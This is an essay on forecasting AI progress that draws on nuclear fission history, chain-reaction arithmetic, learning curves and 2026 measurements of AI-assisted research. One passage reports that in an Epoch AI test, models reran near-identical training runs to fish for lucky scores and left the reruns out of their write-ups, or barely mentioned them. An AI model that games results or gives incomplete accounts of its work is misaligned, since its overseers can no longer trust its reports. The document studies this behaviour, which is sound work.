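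A physicist could have done much better by reading a two-page article. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found barium, a middling-weight element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Meitner and Frisch (1939), in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, explained that the uranium nucleus had split like an overstretched drop of liquid. They calculated the energy from the electrical repulsion between the two halves:

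E = 1.44 × Z₁ × Z₂ / d

- **E** is the energy in MeV.
- **Z₁** and **Z₂** are the electric charges of the two fragments. If one is barium (56), the other must be krypton (36), because uranium has a charge of 92.
- **d** is the distance between their centres as they separate, in millionths of a billionth of a metre. Physicists' estimates of nuclear size at the time put it at about 14.6.

Splitting a uranium nucleus releases 199 MeV by this calculation. Meitner and Frisch checked the figure by a separate method. A uranium atom weighs about one part in a thousand more than the lighter atoms it can split into, and the lost mass becomes roughly the same amount of energy. A chemical reaction releases only a few electronvolts, so anyone who compared the two could see that fission releases millions of times more energy. The article appeared in February 1939, more than six years before the first bomb.

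The calculation left open whether a bomb would work, because each fission also had to release enough neutrons to set off more than one other. Teams in Paris and New York found spare neutrons in March 1939, but most uranium is the heavier isotope, uranium-238, which absorbs them, and many physicists concluded that a bomb was impossible. In 1940, Frisch and Peierls noticed that nobody seemed to have seriously considered using nearly pure uranium-235. They estimated that a bomb containing 5 kilograms of it would equal several thousand tons of dynamite. The Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs were somewhat more powerful.

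Frisch and Peierls were much less accurate about how much uranium a bomb would need. They put the critical mass at about 600 grams, but Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms. Their estimate was too low because they overestimated how readily a neutron splits a nucleus. The error mattered because someone had to separate the uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. They imagined a plant of 100,000 tubes producing 100 grams a day, which would take six days to produce 600 grams but fifteen months to produce 46 kilograms.

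Physicists could predict how powerful a bomb would be long before they could say what it would cost or when anyone would have one. They could not have predicted any of this from the trend in explosives, because every earlier explosive was chemical. A forecaster who expects a similar jump in AI would need something like the 200 MeV released per fission, a quantity that researchers can already calculate and that shows how much better the next kind of system will be. The scaling law comes closest, but it predicts a smooth fall in error rather than a jump.

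### Did a four-year lead decide anything?

The jump in explosive power matters most to people who worry that one country or company could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. Christiano guesses that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was enough for this and that a two-year lead probably was not. Christiano estimates that atomic bombs took about four years to develop and another four to become far more powerful than conventional explosives, at a time when the economy took twenty years to double in size. Christiano thinks a country would need a much longer lead in any other technology. Readers responded to Christiano's request for corrections to the estimate.

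The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, four years and six weeks before the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. During that lead, the United States neither subdued the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building a bomb.

It had few bombs to do it with. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists the whole American arsenal year by year:

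| Year | Weapons | Total power, in millions of tons of TNT |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |

Total power grew very fast over these five years, doubling about every eight months, but it did not increase in a single jump.

The early bomb counts also overstate how ready the arsenal was. In April 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the bomb programme from the army, briefed President Truman. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, describes how the report Truman read left the number of usable bombs blank, and the chairman, David Lilienthal, told him the figure aloud. The report went on to explain that none of the bombs was assembled. The civilian teams that knew how to assemble them had broken up, and the army had not finished training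 replacements. The armed forces estimated that they needed about four hundred bombs, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002).

Aircraft that could carry atomic weapons were also scarce. Jacob Battle, in an account of the early Strategic Air Command, counts only 22 in 1947. They were B-29s, each with room for one atomic bomb, and by the end of the decade they were slow targets for the new jet fighters. Several of Christiano's readers doubted that many of them would have reached a Soviet city.

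The best evidence comes from a secret study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff by six American officers, two each from the army, navy and air force. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet target areas in about 30 days, mostly with atomic bombs. Assuming that every bomb would arrive, they estimated that Soviet industry would lose 30 to 40% of its capacity and as many as 2.7 million people would die. They still concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Most Soviet citizens would become more willing to fight, and the Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe, though fuel shortages would weaken it later.

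The same officers thought the bomb extremely valuable, even if it would not decide a war. They called it the only means of doing rapid and serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and urged the government to prepare to deliver as many bombs as possible.

Christiano replies that the United States probably had a decisive advantage but chose not to use it, for instance to stop the Soviet Union from developing a bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, did argue for a preventive war. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* also attributes the country's restraint to ethical and political limits. One reader argued that this restraint also kept the arsenal small, since the United States built only four bombs in 1947 because it was at peace. The reader added that if the country had kept its factories and air force on a war footing,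 a dozen well-maintained bombs aimed at capitals and arms factories might have been enough to force a surrender.

Nobody can test that argument, but it depends on many things going right. American leaders would have had to decide on war almost as soon as Germany and Japan surrendered, without knowing where much of the Soviet programme was or how long their own monopoly would last. Some planners expected it to last ten or twenty years. The Harmon committee's estimate is stronger evidence against Christiano's figure, because the committee assumed perfect delivery in the monopoly's last year and still expected no surrender. The estimate does not show what a larger arsenal could have done. The United States had 1,169 weapons by 1953, and an eight-year monopoly might have ended very differently from a four-year one.

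Manufacturing caused much of the delay before the bomb became useful. Each weapon needed its own uranium or plutonium, which plants took months or years to produce. A developer can copy a finished language model in minutes, so a lead in AI could turn into large-scale use much sooner. But running millions of copies takes many chips and a lot of electricity, so chip production and power generation still limit how fast use can grow.

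## Could AI progress set off a chain reaction?

Some people who compare AI to the atomic bomb are thinking of the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, achieved in 1942, three years before the bomb. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compares recursive self-improvement to a pile of uranium reaching critical mass. Adding uranium to a small pile changes little. Past a certain size, each splitting atom sets off more than one other on average, and the reaction grows by itself. An AI system below some level of ability might find a few ways to improve itself and then run out, while a slightly better one would keep finding more. In a 2008 essay quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Yudkowsky wrote that such a process should "either peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM". A steady pace would require returns that diminish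 at exactly the right rate, which Yudkowsky thought unlikely.

In a 2015 article for AI Impacts, Katja Grace pointed out that this comparison has nothing to do with the atomic bomb's jump in explosive power, which was worth about 7,000 years of earlier progress. That jump happened to a whole technology when physicists replaced one source of energy with another, whereas a pile going critical is a single object that changes its behaviour within minutes. Grace also considered whether criticality could explain the jump, since the need for a critical mass might have ruled out weak early bombs. But physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if bombs had grown steadily stronger over those years, explosives would still have advanced by about a thousand years' worth of progress every year. The history of weapons is therefore no evidence that AI has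 a critical mass, and that claim needs a separate argument.

AI could also resemble the bomb by drawing on something as new as nuclear energy was. Rob Bensinger and Rohin Shah disagreed about this in a written discussion with Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. Bensinger argued that the power of a new kind of bomb should be predicted from physics, because the history of boats and buildings is almost irrelevant to it. Likewise, he thought people should estimate the effects of a machine that reasons as broadly as humans do by studying that kind of reasoning. Shah agreed that "entirely new physics" would be a good reason to give past technologies less weight, but he saw nothing like it in AI, where scaling up existing systems might be enough to produce general intelligence. The evidence so far favours Shah, since the strongest models of 2026 still learn by predicting text and then by trial and error,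 though a different method could replace these.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose that each step in a process triggers k further steps on average. One initial step triggers k more, those trigger k × k, and so on:

Total = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k), when k is below 1

Multiplying the sum by k gives the same sum without its first term, 1. The sum minus k times the sum is therefore 1, and dividing by (1 − k) gives the formula, 1/(1 − k).

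| k | Total steps from one initial step |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Yudkowsky is right that k = 1 is a sharp boundary. A process with k at 0.99 always stops, and one with k at 1.01 can go on forever. But the total also climbs steeply as k approaches 1. Uranium atoms occasionally split by themselves, so even a pile below the threshold gives off some neutrons, and their number rises in proportion to 1 / (1 − k). Someone adding uranium while watching a neutron counter can therefore tell that the threshold is near before reaching it.

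### How Fermi kept a chain reaction slow

The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi used this kind of reasoning in 1942, when he directed construction of the first pile to sustain a chain reaction. It stood in a rackets court under the stands of Stagg Field, a stadium at the University of Chicago, and contained 330 tonnes of graphite and about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide. Fermi calculated that it would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, on 2 December he ordered his team to pull a control rod out another twelve inches and announced that the radioactivity would now climb without levelling off. The rod was a wooden plank with a sheet of neutron-absorbing cadmium nailed to it. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, and these 14 doublings increased it about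 16,000-fold before Fermi shut the pile down.

The reaction was slow because k was only 1.0006. When each step is 0.06% larger than the last, doubling takes about 1,155 steps. Since doubling took two minutes, each step lasted about a tenth of a second. That is surprisingly long, because most neutrons in such a pile are absorbed or escape within about a thousandth of a second.

The reaction grew slowly because about 0.65% of the neutrons come out late, seconds or even a minute after the atom splits, as its fragments decay. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been about 0.994 and each chain would have died out after about 170 fissions, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived. If Fermi had raised k by another 0.65% or so, the immediate neutrons could have sustained the reaction alone. If k had then exceeded that level by the same 0.06%, the radioactivity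 would have doubled about every second, too fast for anyone to push a plank back in.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that Fermi avoided a disaster because he understood the reaction in advance, and that nobody understands AI nearly as well. The contrast is fair, because Fermi knew k to within a few parts in ten thousand and nobody has a comparable measurement for AI research. Even nuclear physicists sometimes made mistakes. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test was three times as powerful as they had predicted, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not react.

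### What k would mean for AI research

Suppose a new model represents a year of progress at the old pace, and its help with research produces six more months of progress that would not have happened otherwise. Then k is 0.5. If every later round follows the same pattern, the total comes to two years of progress, or ten years if k is 0.9.

How fast this happens depends on how long each round takes. If k is 1.1 and each round takes six months, because developers have to train and test a new model, the size of the improvements doubles about every three and a half years. If a round takes a week, it doubles in a little over seven weeks. Months-long training runs therefore slow the growth, much as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's pile. Some improvements, such as better software tools or a short period of extra training, don't need a new model. A very fast chain reaction would probably need these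 quick improvements to keep k above 1 on their own.

The pile is a poor guide to how a chain reaction in AI would continue, because its k depended mainly on the amount and arrangement of uranium and hardly changed as the neutrons multiplied. In AI, every improvement can change k. A better model does better research, which raises k, but each discovery also uses up one of the easier ideas, which lowers it. k could therefore stay above 1 for several rounds of AI research and then fall below it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in their supplement, though, that a limit need not be low. A supernova's temperature is limited too, but it is still extremely high.

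Computation may hold k down as well. Researchers usually have to run an experiment to find out whether a new training method works, and results from small models don't always carry over to large ones. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / a)

- **S** is how many times faster research goes overall.
- **f** is the share of research time spent on work that AI can speed up.
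- **a** is how many times faster AI makes that work.

If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, research as a whole goes only 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, research would go at most five times faster, because researchers would still spend the other 20% of the original time waiting for experiments to run. Adding more AI researchers doesn't help if they all share the same chips. But the 20% is not fixed, because a good researcher can stop a hopeless experiment early or rewrite code to run faster.

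Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, asked how much a million AI systems, each better than the best human AI researchers, would speed up progress. They concluded that the data and assumptions behind existing answers are less reliable than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

Chip designers use computers, so a critic could say that progress in chips was already feeding on itself. To test how strong this feedback was, Yudkowsky asked in *Sustained Strong Recursion* how much later the next generation of computers would arrive if Intel's engineers had only machines from 1998, and how much sooner if they had sealed machines from 2018. If neither change would make much difference, the feedback is weak. An AI company could try something similar by giving some research teams last year's models and others the newest ones.

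### Would there be any warning?

A chain reaction could be very fast without starting suddenly. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that somebody will build AI that speeds up research a little before anyone builds AI that speeds it up enormously. On this view, k rises gradually, and research accelerates for some time before k reaches 1. Anyone who expects a sudden start needs a further reason to think some crucial ability will appear all at once.

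Yudkowsky's reason came from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA but differ enormously in what they can do, which suggests that a small change to a brain can sometimes make a large difference. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* replies that for most of its history, evolution did not select directly for intelligence. Once it did, intelligence may have increased quickly without crossing any threshold in how brains work. AI developers, by contrast, have been trying to make their systems more capable all along.

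For a while, language models seemed to provide more direct evidence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which smaller models failed and larger ones succeeded. For example, versions of GPT-3 trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations scored close to zero on a test that included three-digit addition, and scores rose sharply once training reached that level. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted this.

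Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had created most of these jumps. Suppose that a sum has a five-digit answer and that the examiner gives credit only if all five digits are right:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

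As models get larger, the first column can rise smoothly while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's improvement looked gradual. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly sudden abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one for multiple-choice questions and one requiring an exact match.

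Later work has found some jumps that the scoring doesn't explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues reported that on certain tests models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a particular level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Such jumps can sometimes be predicted. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would begin to succeed without that training. In some cases their method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation.

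That warning is useful but modest, since the computation used to train leading models has been growing by about that much every year. It also covers only part of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he adds that loss doesn't depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve scientific problems.

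All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate. A program with one faulty line may not run at all. If a research task has twenty steps that must all succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 93% to 96% raises the share of finished tasks from 23% to 44%. Small, steady improvements in a model can therefore make a sudden difference to the people relying on it, and perhaps to k.

### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

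OpenAI's own figures rose by about that much in seven months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, models that work through a task by themselves, finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results:

| Time the task would take a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
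| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. If they stopped assigning tasks that the agents usually failed, the success rate would rise even if the agents were no better.

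The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computation, or 40% of its staff, to keep these agents. The exact percentages mean little, because the question was hypothetical and, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), 101 people answered it. But if researchers would give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their chips, computation may already be scarcer than staff. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgment about research. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

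Doing tasks that a researcher has chosen is different from deciding what to try. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether models can decide what to try. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on a GPU, the kind of chip used to train models, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method invented by people, new to both models, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

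GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods it already had access to. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until luck produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. If people have to check every result this carefully, they lose much of the time that automating research is supposed to save.

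Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training but still didn't match it, so coming up with ideas was not the only difficulty. But the test covered only one invention, and because researchers usually publish the methods that worked, it compared the models with a human success rather than an ordinary attempt. Many human researchers given 3,000 hours of chip time would also fail to match a good paper.

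In an earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that people had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the people behind the original research rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they help explain why good benchmark scores may overstate progress. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that most benchmarks consist of narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check.

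An AI company can speed up its research without handing whole projects to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of the company's research AI performs. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, with a person supervising. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself. If that 26% had taken no time and Claude had helped with nothing else, the formula above would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times.

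The closest thing to a measurement of the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They found that a combined benchmark score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

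METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Nobody ran a controlled experiment, and outsiders cannot check the guess properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The score also covers only well-specified tasks, so it may miss slower progress elsewhere.

k can't be calculated from a speed-up of 1.7 alone. If AI's help stayed at its October level, progress would continue at the new speed, or slow down as ideas became harder to find, and there would be no chain reaction. For k to exceed 1, each new model has to add enough extra speed to make the next improvement larger still. To tell whether that is happening, METR would need to measure how the speed-up changes over several generations of models, rather than compare only two periods.

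With so little evidence about k, well-informed people disagree by a decade or more. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, Patel instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

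Progress in mathematics supports Patel's view, but mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply, so a model can keep trying until it succeeds. In AI research, a single serious attempt may use thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and luck can make a useless method look good, as it did in Epoch AI's test. These are reasons to expect AI research to move more slowly than mathematics did, though OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate in seven months and the models Epoch AI tested already have successors. Even if Patel is right about how soon AI will match the best researchers, Erdil's later date for full automation could be correct, because those AI researchers would also have to wait for experiments.

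## Does a language model's skill grow the way a craftsman's does?

People who compare language models to craftsmen expect each improvement to take more work than the last, until progress levels off near a master's level. Research on practice strongly supports the prediction that improvement gets harder. It gives much less support to a ceiling at a master's level, and some of what language models did in 2026 contradicts that ceiling.

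### How practice makes people faster

Psychologists often measure skill by how long a person takes to do a task. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, state the usual finding as the power law of practice. In its simplest form it reads:

T = a · N⁻ᵇ

- **T** is the time the task takes.
- **N** is the number of times the person has done it.
- **a** is the time the first attempt took.
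- **b** sets how quickly the time falls.

If b is 0.3, ten times as much practice halves the time a task takes. A potter who spends 60 minutes on a first bowl would spend 30 on the tenth, 15 on the hundredth and 7.5 on the thousandth. Each halving saves fewer minutes than the one before and takes ten times as many bowls.

Factories show a similar pattern. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, reports that fighters, bombers and transport planes all had learning curves with slopes of about 80%, meaning that each doubling of output cut the labour per plane by about a fifth (b = 0.32). Work paced by people improved faster than work paced by machines. But Anglim (2011), in a doctoral thesis on how people acquire skills, points out that factory curves mix the workers' learning with other improvements, such as new technology.

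The most famous evidence on how manual skill grows is a 1959 study by the British psychologist E. R. F. W. Crossman, who published the speeds of women operating cigar-making machines in one workshop. Later accounts garbled the study, and one described a single cigar roller in Cuba, so Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019), in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*, checked the original article and Crossman's thesis. The study covered ten women with very different amounts of experience, and their time per cigar was still falling slightly after more than ten million cigars. The machines must have imposed some minimum time, but the data never reached it. Crossman compared different workers instead of following the same ones over time, so if slow workers tended to leave, the veterans would have looked faster even without the extra practice.

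Complex work can follow the same pattern. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* reports that Isaac Asimov took 237 months (nearly 20 years) to write his first hundred books and a little under four years to write his fourth hundred. With b at 0.3, the fourth hundred would have taken about half as long as the first, but he needed only about a fifth of the time. *The Learning Curve for Writing Books* concludes that a lifetime of practice sometimes follows the curve seen in laboratories. Speed is a poor measure of mastery, though. Rosenbaum and Janczyk mention a violinist who has practised a slow movement for years and doesn't want to play it faster.

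Averaging over many people may also partly explain the curve's shape. In 2000 the psychologists Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort compared the power law with an exponential curve, in which the time above some minimum shrinks by the same percentage with every attempt. According to Rosenbaum and Janczyk, the exponential fitted individuals better, while the power law fitted the averages better. A later experiment in which 16 people traced shapes in a mirror gave the same result.

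Suppose, for example, that two workers both start 100 seconds above their minimum time. One halves that excess every 10 attempts and the other every 100. Over the first 10 attempts, their average excess falls by 28%. By the hundredth attempt, the quick learner has almost nothing left to gain, and over the next 10 attempts the average excess falls by only 7%. Each worker's excess shrinks by a constant percentage per attempt, but the average shrinks by a smaller percentage as practice continues, much as it would under a power law. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* cites an extensive simulation study that found the same effect.

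Heathcote and Brown returned to the question with colleagues in 2018. *Refining the Law of Practice* favours a delayed exponential, in which slow progress comes before rapid gains, for most of the kinds of task they examined. Individuals can also improve in jumps when they switch to a better method, but averaging over many people hides these jumps. Anglim adds that performance is more likely to get worse at first when an instructor imposes the switch. Developers made a similar switch when they added trial-and-error training to imitation, and a curve fitted to progress under imitation alone could not have predicted what followed.

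The curve researchers choose to fit partly determines whether they find a ceiling on skill. The exponential curve has a limit built in, while the simplest power law predicts that endless practice would cut the time a task takes to zero, which Anglim calls implausible. Adding a minimum time to the formula fixes this, but someone still has to practise long enough to show where the minimum is.

### A short career and a growing budget

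The scaling law for language models is also a power law, with computation in place of practice and prediction error in place of time. The table compares the two laws, using an exponent b of 0.3 for the person and Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of about 0.05 for the model.

| Increase in practice or computation | Fall in a person's time | Fall in a model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 50% | 11% |
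| 1,000 times | 87% | 29% |
| 1,000,000 times | 98% | 50% |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't show that people learn better. A small fall in error can accompany a large change in what a model can do, as it did in GPT-4's bar exam results.

A forecast depends more on how fast the effort grows. A potter who makes the same number of bowls every year doubles their total practice in the second year and gets 19% faster. In the twenty-first year, their total grows by only 5%, and they get 1.5% faster. The power law has no ceiling, but the potter's progress has almost stopped. Halving their time per bowl again would take another 180 years. Much of the apparent limit on a craftsman's skill may therefore come from the length of a career.

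Developers have been multiplying computation by about four every year. At that rate, a model's error falls by about 7% a year without slowing. If computation grew by the same amount each year instead of the same factor, the part of AI progress that comes from computation would slow as a potter's does. The craft comparison could therefore turn out to be right about the pace because developers run out of money, chips or electricity, which has nothing to do with mastery.

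Kaplan and colleagues also derived their scaling law by comparing many separately trained models, so their curve is more like Crossman's data on ten women than a record of one potter's career.

Two learners can have the same learning curve without learning in the same way. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) argues that the curve's shape depends mainly on the situations a learner meets, more than on the learner. Progress is exponential if the situations are all much alike, and follows a power law if many of them are rare. A carpenter who makes drawers every week soon learns to make them well, but may wait years for a second spiral staircase. The arithmetic is the same as for the two workers above, with common and rare jobs in place of quick and slow learners. Text is full of rare words and facts, so on this view almost anything that learned from it would show a power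 law.

Different mechanisms can also produce nearly the same curve. Crossman thought workers found quicker methods by chance, and that better methods became harder to find as the workers improved. Rosenbloom and Newell explained the speed-up by chunking, or storing a familiar group of items as a single unit, and wrote a computer program that got faster this way. When Rosenbaum and Janczyk simulated a random search like Crossman's, a power law and an exponential each accounted for more than 99% of the variation. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a study of how AI systems learn from experience in realistic settings, several S-shaped curves also fitted the results almost equally well, so the choice between them had to rest on which mechanism was most plausible.

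A forecaster can therefore use the shared curve to predict that each further gain will take a larger increase in effort, but not to predict whether models will stop improving at the level of a human master.

### Can an imitator surpass the people it imitates?

The best argument for a ceiling rests on how a model is trained, not on any curve. In *On the future of language models*, from about mid-2023, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that a model trained only to predict human text should improve more slowly once its answers are about as good as the best human ones, because it knows a subject such as law through what people have written about it. Many people reason that an AI system improving quickly as it approaches human level will probably keep going well past it, since nothing is special about human ability. Cotton-Barratt replied that this doesn't straightforwardly apply to such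 a model.

Cotton-Barratt discussed several exceptions to this argument. One is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a page might give a very long number followed by its prime factors. The writer may have started with the factors and multiplied them, which is easy, but a model predicting the page has to factor the number, which is hard. A perfect predictor of human writing would therefore have to be more capable than people. Cotton-Barratt doubted that a real model could come close to perfect prediction, because it does only a limited amount of calculation for each token and gets its information about the world mainly from text.

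A model also imitates many masters, including lawyers, chemists and poets, and it has read more widely than any person. If ten carpenters each make a different mistake, someone who copies the most common choice at every step could build a better cabinet than any of them. A model that only imitates might therefore outperform the best individual, though it would still depend on what people collectively know.

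Time to think can raise the limit again, because language models, like people, usually give better answers when they can reflect. Cotton-Barratt suggested that a model with human-level first thoughts might, by reflecting, match what groups of people could do by working slowly and carefully. Developers could then train the next model on those better answers, which would raise the standard it imitates.

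The most important exception is training on tasks with a clear measure of success. In such training the model keeps whatever works, whether or not a person has ever done it, much as Crossman's cigar makers were thought to keep any method that saved time. *On the future of language models* predicted that this training could make models better than top human players at choosing chess moves intuitively. It also expected early improvement in software, because success is easy to measure. It did not expect similar progress soon on goals such as building a very profitable company, because developers would have too little training data. It considered research harder too, since it is often unclear which of two approaches is better.

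Most of this has held up well. But the ceiling applies to one training method, and the developers of the leading models now use others as well.

### How long game programs took to pass the champions

Board games are the longest record of machines passing through the range of human ability. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) give these dates:

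| Game | From beginner to the level of the best human | Progress after that |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years (1957–2006) | At least 14 years, and continuing in 2020 |
| Go | More than 30 years (before 1987–2017) | At least 3 years, and continuing in 2020 |
| Draughts | About 38 years (1956–1994) | 13 years, until a program could play perfectly |

Chess has the most useful figures because both players and programs have ratings. A beginner's rating is about 800, and the highest any human had reached by 2020 was 2882. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match did not prove that it was the better player overall. AI Impacts therefore says that programs overtook the best human players in 2006, when a program called Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902 and Kasparov had 2851.

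Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they reached human mastery. Their best rating rose by about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and by about 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020, when it reached 3558. By the standard rating formula, the 2020 program would score about 98% against the 2006 one. The two rates are approximate, because the 1957 rating comes from a diagram that gives no source and ratings from computer lists may not match human ones exactly. But a natural ceiling near human mastery would have produced a much larger difference between the rates.

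Go is a more direct test of imitation, and in that game, at least, a program reached the top without learning from human examples. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. That October DeepMind presented a version that had learned only by playing against itself. Grace reports that it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie.

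The rules of draughts set a ceiling on skill. By 2007, researchers had shown that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and nobody can improve on perfect play. The program Chinook became world champion in 1994 without winning a match against the best human player, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew because of illness after six draws.

AI can also be slow to pass through the range of human skill, even on tasks where the best human performance is not a limit. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft. In image classification, AI took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. All these tasks have exact rules or known answers, so they show what can happen when a computer can measure success, but not how far an AI system can get at work whose quality people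 have to judge.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the clearest case of language models surpassing human masters. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

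By July, a counterexample found with Claude Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when polynomial equations can be reversed, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Problems with both properties suit trial-and-error training very well.

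In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found the proof with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

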